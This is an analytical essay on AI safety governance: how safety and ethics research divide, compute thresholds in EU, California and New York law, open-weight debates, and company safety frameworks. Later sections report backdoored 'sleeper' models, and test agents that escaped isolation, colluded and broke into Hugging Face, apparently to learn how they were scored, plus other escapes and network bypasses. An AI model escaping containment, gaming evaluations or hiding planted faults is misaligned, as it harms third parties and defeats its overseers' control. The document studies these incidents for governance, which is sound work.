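Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This was partly inevitable, because Silva's rules normally classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics papers. Silva acknowledged the problem and offered three measures meant to be independent of these labels. One of them, how often safety papers mention race, plainly depends on the labels. The other two are more convincing. Of 254 papers focused on race, 55 per cent appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5 per cent of all the papers, and only three of the 254 papers described racial harm in the language of safety.

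The definition also greatly affected the size of the safety class. Silva chose a narrow definition because it matches the risks that trigger action in most AI companies' policies. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had used a broader one that included robustness. Among papers in both studies, Silva's screening agreed with Roytburg on 81 per cent of those Roytburg had put under ethics, but on only 27 per cent of the 1,882 put under safety. It moved most of the other safety papers to reliability or general machine learning.

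Silva concluded that whether a harm is classed as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not how severely. The study did not measure severity, so its data cannot establish this. The data do show that research on racial harm is rarely labelled as safety research.

Both studies found few papers directly about catastrophe, whichever definition they used. Silva counted 28 papers (1.3 per cent of the safety class) on dangerous capabilities, biological risk, deceptive models and ways of controlling them. That figure probably understates how much of this work is being done. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many safety researchers work at companies or non-profits and publish online because conferences are too slow for them.

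### Two groups that seldom meet

Roytburg found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations on papers were within either safety or ethics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later classed 95.4 per cent of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the other field. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss tensions between the fields, but measured it by how little a paper engaged with the other field or combined the two fields' ideas. A paper on making image recognition more reliable would probably count as disengaged even if its authors had no opinion about AI ethics.

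Some of the separation comes from training and limited resources. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers across both fields and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies of people less and collaborated less across disciplines. Respondents also said they lacked the time, money and access to participants that such studies need. Most of the sample came from a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so the division elsewhere may be wider.

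The open disagreement is about priorities. Researchers who study discrimination can point to harms that have already happened. Silva cites a health algorithm in use that referred too few Black patients for care, and facial analysis whose errors varied by race and gender. People can measure such harms and hold someone responsible for them. After the March 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors objected that the letter's references to "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from the companies that build and profit from these systems.

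Researchers on catastrophic risk reply that some harms would be too large to correct afterwards. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks, said in 2023 that if humanity became extinct, all the other issues would cease to matter. That is a strong reason to study extinction if its probability is more than negligible and research can reduce it, but it doesn't justify leaving discrimination out of the definition of safety. These researchers can also argue from Silva's figures, 28 papers out of 69,290, that academic conferences neglect catastrophes rather than favour them.

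### The Asilomar AI principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. The conference produced 23 voluntary principles, which a California legislative resolution later reproduced in full, as LegiScan records.

Blue and Hogan (2024) argued in *Getting democracy wrong* that the principles drew attention away from existing harms by promoting longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority. They also objected that the public had no chance to shape the agenda and that well-known critics of AI, including Gebru, Bender and Safiya Noble, were absent. Finally, they thought the process strengthened industry's control. Berg himself had warned in 2008 that this kind of self-governance would come too late once company scientists dominated a field.

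The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) weakens the criticism of scope. Only five of the 23 principles come under "Longer-term Issues", and others cover personal privacy, the use of AI in courts, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. Blue and Hogan have a stronger case about what is missing, since no principle mentions discrimination or bias, although one is that AI should respect human dignity, rights and cultural diversity. But most of the works they cite as evidence of existing harms came out after the Asilomar conference, and the two main AI ethics conferences began only in 2018. The organisers could have invited individual critics, but researchers in the neighbouring field were only starting to organise.

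The criticism of the process is stronger. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) (2017) at Cambridge reported that all three of its co-founders gave talks or sat on panels, and that sister institutes in Cambridge and Oxford also took part. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drafted a list from published reports, surveyed the attendees, had small groups revise it and then polled all the attendees, keeping only principles that at least 90 per cent supported. This gave attendees much more say than Berg's show of hands in 1975, but gave outsiders none. The 90 per cent threshold may explain why Blue and Hogan found many of the principles vague, since vague wording is easier for nine people in ten to accept.

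Not all attendees shared the institute's concerns. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the principles, said the suggestion that superhuman AI was imminent distracted from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorism.

A defender of the principles could say that specialising in severe risks is an ordinary division of labour. Earthquake engineers can leave house fires to others without implying that fires are harmless. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh saw some merit in separate work, which lets each group pursue its own questions and avoid some divisive arguments. They also warned that neither field may study problems that involve both, and that each may rediscover what the other already knows. The comparison with engineers is weaker when specialists use the general name for their own part of the field. Fire researchers could fairly object if earthquake engineers called their subject "building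 safety" and advised governments under that title.

### Expansion, monopoly or autonomy?

Expansion, one of Gieryn's three goals for boundary-work, explains little of this dispute. Safety research grew quickly at the conferences Silva studied, but ethics papers also increased, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total. At the seven technical conferences, however, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025.

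Monopoly fits better, because safety and ethics researchers both say they protect people from AI, and they compete to be the experts others consult. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright, though such papers were rare in both fields. Some ethics researchers may not want the safety label. Silva warned against absorbing research on race into safety on safety's existing terms.

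Autonomy is a better explanation for companies than for academics. A company gains if the public thinks AI's dangers lie in the future, because its current products then face less scrutiny. One of the principles is evidence against this reading, since it holds that the designers and builders of advanced AI share responsibility for its use and misuse, which is the opposite of blaming the users. But signing it cost nothing, so it is weak evidence of how a company would behave if responsibility became expensive.

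### Lost attention or a shifted cost?

Losing attention or grants harms a field, but it does not mean the field has taken on anyone else's precautions. The 2017 principles fail the five-condition test for a burden shift because they gave AI ethics researchers no new duty.

It is not clear that AI ethics lost money to AI safety. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds Transformer, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Much of AI safety's money comes from donors who worry about catastrophe and might not have paid for research on discrimination instead. But ministers and newspapers have limited attention, so concern about catastrophe can draw it away from discrimination.

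The best candidate for a shifted burden is research on filters and training that stop models from producing offensive language. Silva found several papers showing that these measures harm some of the people they should protect, especially speakers of African American English. The papers presented this as an ethics problem, even though a safety measure had caused it. If developers leave testing for these harms to ethics researchers, they have passed on part of the work of making their product safe.

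That would still not show that one field had shifted a burden onto another. Some of these filters detect hate speech, and the people who built them may have had no connection with research on catastrophic risk. Ethics researchers also chose the work, and may find such faults more easily because they know the communities affected. But only someone who can change the model or its filter can fix them.

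A narrow definition of AI safety is more likely to shift burdens onto others once a law adopts it. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination among the harms that a safe system should avoid. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, mainly covered mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Under a law like SB 1047, a developer could meet its safety duties without testing for discrimination. Unless another law required that testing, it would fall to customers or outside researchers.

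## Which AI systems count as dangerous: size and capability thresholds

After choosing which harms to prevent, lawmakers must decide which AI models to regulate. Nobody can test a model's abilities, the obvious basis for that decision, until the model exists. Most laws therefore start with a compute threshold, which classes a model as dangerous if its training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A developer can work out how many operations training will use before it begins.

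### Two open letters and a request for licences

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It gave no way of telling whether another model was more powerful. The signers wanted developers to make existing systems safer and more accurate, and to agree with independent experts on safety rules that outsiders would audit. They did not want to halt AI research in general.

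The threshold therefore permitted everything that companies had already built, as well as the next model of any company still behind OpenAI. Some signers ran such companies. Fortune (2023) named Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, along with Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. A pause would have hurt them less than OpenAI and given them time to catch up. Commercial advantage cannot explain most of the letter's 31,810 signatures, which included those of academics with no competing model to sell.

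In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a different threshold to a US Senate subcommittee. He said a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability, and should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects. He thought the ability to help create new biological agents would make a great threshold, but that compute would be the easiest to use. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also proposed licences that month. Licensing would have covered OpenAI's own future models, but an established company with lawyers and government contacts would have found it easier to comply than a newcomer approaching the threshold would. Congress did not create the agency.

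In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute set a much higher threshold in a new statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 134,000 people have now signed.

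The ban proposed in the statement would have allowed every AI system then in use, including models far more powerful than GPT-4. The leading companies could have kept their current products but would have had to give up their long-term plans. But the signers did not explain how anyone could know in advance that a training run would produce superintelligence, so a government could not enforce the ban without setting a second threshold that was easier to measure.

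### Estimating training compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training text, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

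training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Two open-weight models that Meta released in 2024 are useful examples.

- **70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:** 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- **405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:** 6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

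The European Union (EU) sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10<sup>26</sup>. The smaller model is below all three thresholds. The larger one is at almost four times the European threshold but well below the American ones. If Meta had trained the smaller model on about 24 trillion tokens, that model would have exceeded the European threshold without being bigger.

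The formula leaves out later rounds of training, which can add a lot to the total. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts.

A bigger problem is that compute measures the effort put into a model rather than the danger it poses. Better methods let developers get more ability from the same number of operations. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can pass on abilities with little compute. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that it could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier despite China's shortage of chips. That month a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). We can't tell from the price how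 much compute its developer used, but a threshold based only on compute could miss a capable model trained with little of it.

### Three laws

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Size of company | Any | Full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
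| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, guard against theft | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk tests; report incidents within 15 days | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours and help pay for the state's oversight office |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

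The European law formally classifies models by capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", and compute above 10<sup>25</sup> operations only creates a presumption that a model has them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must report within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

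Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Before enforcement began, France and Germany had wanted to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, who had no commercial interest in the change, also supported revising it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to a change. The figure was still in the law at the end of July.

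California's legislators passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047. Anthropic supported the bill and several technology trade groups opposed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They spared smaller companies by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. They also helped the largest companies, which the bill still covered, when they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million.

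New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, and it included some smaller models distilled from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They replace the spending test with California's revenue test, and the new definitions omit distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that legislators cut the maximum fines by 90%.

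Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though it is a reasonable measure of who can afford to comply. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells little could train one of the world's most capable models and avoid most of the duties, although New York's original test would have covered it.

Neither state defines dangerous capabilities in much detail. Both laws describe catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon. The laws determine which large developers must set capability thresholds, but each developer chooses its own and publishes them in its safety framework. A developer can be fined for breaking its own rules.

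### Research, small developers and open weights

The EU AI Act exempts models that developers create and use solely for scientific research. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warned companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it is unreleased. Under the Commission's guidance, a model also counts as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it provides to others, or in ways that affect people's rights.

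The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts academic AI research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, and also exempts Empire AI, a public research consortium. This exemption depends on who does the work, whereas the one in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 depended on how much bomb material a research facility could make. The difference matters little while few universities can afford 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but could matter more if compute becomes much cheaper.

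Small developers have a broader exemption. In *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, the legislators write that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They acknowledge that such companies might one day build models that pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law. A smaller company that passes the compute threshold must still report serious incidents and publish basic information about its model.

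European officials also exempt most people who modify someone else's model from a developer's responsibilities, which normally apply only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Meta's larger model, that would be about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the threshold for the strictest duties. The rule protects thousands of ordinary users, but it also exempts someone who removes a model's safety training, because that usually takes far less compute.

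The EU excuses free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they reach the level of systemic risk, where they have the same duties as closed models. California and New York count making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so developers cannot avoid the law by releasing a model's weights.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In 2025 the policy researchers Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating AI companies according to their research spending, rather than regulating individual models. Such a rule would cover a company's unreleased models and would not become outdated when training methods changed, but a small company could build something dangerous without being covered.

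Anthropic combined the two approaches in a federal law it proposed in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the law would apply to models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and the spending test would catch the rich start-up that California's law misses. The companies covered, including Anthropic itself, would need independent tests, and the government could block a dangerous release.

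OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI described preemption, which would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, in far more detail than it defined its thresholds. Companies would therefore know which state laws no longer applied to them before anyone knew which models the new rules would cover.

### The marginal-risk argument for open weights

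On 24 July 2026 more than 200 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. They urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Many supporters of open weights rely on an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. It has four premises:

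1. Regulators should compare a new model with the tools people already have, rather than with a world where nobody can do harm.
2. Compared with those tools, an open-weight model gives attackers little extra help.
3. Defenders gain at least as much from open weights as attackers do.
4. Restrictions would do serious damage to competition and research, and would not remove the models already in circulation.

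If all four are true, governments should not treat open models more strictly than closed ones.

The first premise follows Coase's advice to start from the actual situation, but each release changes that situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten models in a row each raise the chance of a successful attack by one percentage point. Each release looks minor compared with the one before it, but together they raise the chance by ten points. Laws in California and New York partly address this problem. They exclude the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if they can find it somewhere other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's.

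The second premise, about how much extra help an open model gives an attacker, was easier to defend when open models were far behind closed ones. Kimi K3 weakened it by narrowing that gap. Amodei pointed out that an open model can add to the danger even if a closed one has the same abilities, because its developer can hardly monitor its use and cannot withdraw it. The signers conceded that these are "real and distinct risks", but replied that outsiders may fail to notice when a closed model has been breached or misused. They did not estimate how much an open model helps an attacker.

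The signers' main example was computer security, where defenders can use capable models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Amodei doubted that the same would be true of biology, because a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He presented this as a worry rather than a finding, and wanted tests before release to settle the question. Defenders could still be able to act first against one kind of attack but not another, so a single answer for all open models would be a mistake.

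**The drawbacks of restrictions.** Critics of open weights accept much of the fourth premise. Amodei agreed that open models increase access and competition. He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models because the people who worry him are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. But a requirement to test the most capable models before release would have much smaller drawbacks than a ban, and could prevent a release that nobody could reverse.

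The argument therefore works well for models with modest abilities but weakens as models approach the frontier. Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the letter's signers sell the chips, cloud services or software that people use with open ones. OpenAI has interests on both sides. Two days before the letter, Axios reported that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open models.

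### Restraint, a barrier to rivals or a line beyond present work

Several companies supported thresholds that covered their own models, which counts against the view that companies were using thresholds to protect themselves. Anthropic supported SB 53 and proposed a federal law that would cover its models. It also backed a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

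This is some evidence of genuine restraint, but its strength depends on how much the rules would make Anthropic give up. California's legislators noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 mostly required Anthropic to continue what it was doing. Outside testing and a government veto would be a much greater sacrifice. But Anthropic has only proposed these, and a company loses little by supporting a bill that may never pass.

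David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet (Fortune, 2026). The revenue thresholds are good evidence against this, because they exempt the start-ups that such rules would be meant to keep out. Sacks has a better case on open weights. If a closed model fails a safety test, its developer may be able to add a filter and release it anyway, while an open model's developer may have to abandon the release. The same rules could therefore place a heavier burden on developers of open models. That would be unfair only if the difference in risk did not justify the extra burden, and neither side has measured that difference.

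Other thresholds seem to have been set just above what their authors were doing at the time. The pause letter is the clearest example. Another is the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which President Biden used in an executive order of October 2023, when no known model had reached it. But a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as companies train larger ones, so it soon stops exempting their current work unless someone keeps raising it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions so that they still describe frontier models. Raising the threshold would be reasonable if new evidence showed that larger models are safe. If officials raise it only because companies are training larger models, they will exempt models that legislators in 2025 considered dangerous enough to regulate.

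None of the three laws meets all five conditions for a burden shift. Legislators wrote them, although companies and their trade groups influenced the text. The main duties fall on the largest developers. Smaller companies gained most from the exemptions but did not pass their duties to another field.

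## Which of their own research AI companies restrict

California and New York let each large developer choose its own capability thresholds, so each company decides how much of its research to restrict. Training and testing ever more capable models is an AI company's main work, whereas virologists could give up the ferret experiments and still study influenza.

### How a safety framework works

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies that had published one. OpenAI's version shows the usual steps:

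1. The company names the risks it will track. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) these are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.
2. It sets capability thresholds for each risk. OpenAI has two, called High and Critical. One way for a model to be Critical for cyberattacks is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.
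3. Staff test new models against the thresholds.
4. If a model reaches a threshold, or staff cannot rule it out, the company adds safeguards such as monitoring, filters and protection against theft.
5. Managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, senior managers decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

The procedure depends on the tests. In its list of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its early tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but said that showing this was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

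A company can still release a model that reaches its highest risk threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's next model, Astra, might reach that threshold, called Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, the company's first for any model. By 11 September Astra was on sale with extra safeguards, and demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

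Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also start from dangerous capabilities, but the companies have taken on different duties.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Risks | Include chemical and biological weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Include misuse, models with unintended goals, and automated AI research |
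| Main duties | Publish safety goals and reports that estimate the risk from its models | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Detect dangerous capability levels and apply matching security and other safeguards |
| Who checks the company's judgement | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | A committee of the board | Mostly people inside the company |

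Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Google DeepMind added a section on governance to the latest revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, but the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the section thin.

### How the thresholds have moved

OpenAI relaxed its rules most clearly in April 2025. It had previously promised not to release any model it rated above medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The exception for rivals' releases again rests on the marginal-risk argument, and it lets the least careful company set the standard for the others.

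OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, because it thought persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. It planned to rely instead on its terms of service, such as restrictions on using its models in political campaigns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi was unconvinced and quoted OpenAI's old Critical threshold, which described a model persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a category for harmful manipulation, along with the risk that a model might resist being shut down, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Both companies had access to much the same research, so the evidence about risk probably does not explain both decisions.

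In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In February 2026 it rewrote the policy completely and gave more weight to published goals and risk reports. Anthropic (2026) explained that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In April it clarified that it was still free to pause even when the policy did not require it, which is a weaker safeguard than a promise to pause. The current version also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

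Some of Anthropic's smaller changes also loosened its rules. In October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, it doubled the time allowed between rounds to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its next security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The timing was convenient for Anthropic, but staff may only discover which parts of a standard are impractical when they try to meet it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added protection against insiders in April 2026.

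Anthropic has tightened its policy too. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state with moderate resources develop weapons, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its power over outside reviews. Not all the revisions favour the companies, but the promises they weakened include those that would have been hardest to keep, such as Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's limit on risky releases.

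### Release, internal use or training?

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI's framework mainly restricted public release. A High rating required safeguards before deployment, and only a Critical rating required them during development. No model before Astra had been rated Critical, so the development requirement had never applied. OpenAI monitored its largest training runs and the coding agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) its staff used, but not every experiment in which a model could use tools. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomed its attention to models that misbehave inside the company but said that version committed OpenAI to little.

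Internal use matters because these companies now do much of their research with AI. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of human labour. A badly behaved model could therefore damage the company's or someone else's code or computers long before any customer used it.

The other companies' frameworks extend further on paper. Anthropic's 2023 promise covered development as well as release, and Google DeepMind has committed to looking for dangerous capabilities throughout a model's life. But looking for a capability is a much weaker commitment than stopping an experiment. The law adds some pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices match legal requirements in California and the EU. The company said that some of its internal practices go beyond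 those requirements, which suggests it could drop them without breaking the law.

### Why researchers build faulty models

Some safety research needs a model that behaves badly. Researchers cannot count on recognising a deceptive model when one appears, so they train a model with a known fault, then check whether their tests find it and whether further training removes it. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described models they had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the fault, and one method made the models better at hiding it.

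This resembles gain-of-function research, since scientists in both fields create a hazard to learn how to defend against it. In an especially close parallel, an OpenAI study of September 2026 looked for instructions that could spread from one AI agent to another like a computer worm, and found some. The researchers worked only in simulations and saw no effect outside them, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI published the result because the method of attack was new. Influenza researchers had similarly argued that the ferret experiments should be published because people watching for a danger need to know what it looks like.

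The comparison is poor for most faulty models, though. An enhanced virus is worrying because it can do something the natural one cannot, whereas a model with a planted fault is usually no more capable than the model it came from. Researchers can often use a small model that would do little harm if it escaped. A model also needs powerful computers to run, and whoever controls those computers can switch it off. Most importantly, ordinary commercial training produces the most capable models. A ban on faulty models would not affect that training, and it would remove one way of checking whether the resulting models are safe.

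The comparison works better for tests of dangerous abilities. Evaluators may turn off a model's safeguards to find out the worst it could do, and if they have not contained it properly, the test itself can cause the harm. A complete ban on these tests would be a mistake, because the company would release models without knowing their abilities. A rule on containment, like the one the molecular biologists wrote at Asilomar, makes more sense.

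### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explained that the company had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The company had also tried to isolate them from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated with one another anyway, and that about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

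OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the prototype was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for High-rated models only before deployment, so it would not have required them for the prototype even if the prototype deserved that rating.

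An experiment in which Hugging Face had no part compromised the company's systems. A company in that position has to find out what the intruders reached and repair the damage, whoever was at fault. OpenAI paid for its own investigation and brought in outside advisers. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company did not pay them, but they accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000.

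The METR investigation was more independent than an internal review, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from METR's scope. METR acknowledged that it had considered whether its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some drafting decisions. It stood by its conclusions and said OpenAI had been very forthcoming.

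Other companies had similar accidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and disclosed three escapes, 北京商报 reported. The two companies affected had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Meta disclosed that one of its unfinished models had hacked a third party's system, and attributed this to an error by an outside testing firm, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Anthropic's escapes also happened during tests by an outside partner, after someone had misconfigured the network. These explanations may be accurate, but Gieryn's theory also predicts that companies would blame a contractor.

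There have probably been more incidents than the known ones. Fortune reported in September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across the major companies and wants companies to log every incident and let independent researchers investigate the most serious.

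### What OpenAI gave up

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also halted reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored. Safety experiments also had to meet the new security rules, but OpenAI moved them to approved systems first.

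On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the run, 日本時事新聞 reported. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause a run if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. Either staff missed that deadline or the system had not marked this alert as top priority.

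OpenAI abandoned the run and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued, so the pause directly burdened OpenAI rather than its customers.

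The company changed its rules while the pause was still in force. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed on 28 September that developers be required to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning, though it treated full safety cases as a goal to work towards. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each document, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, training would stop automatically.

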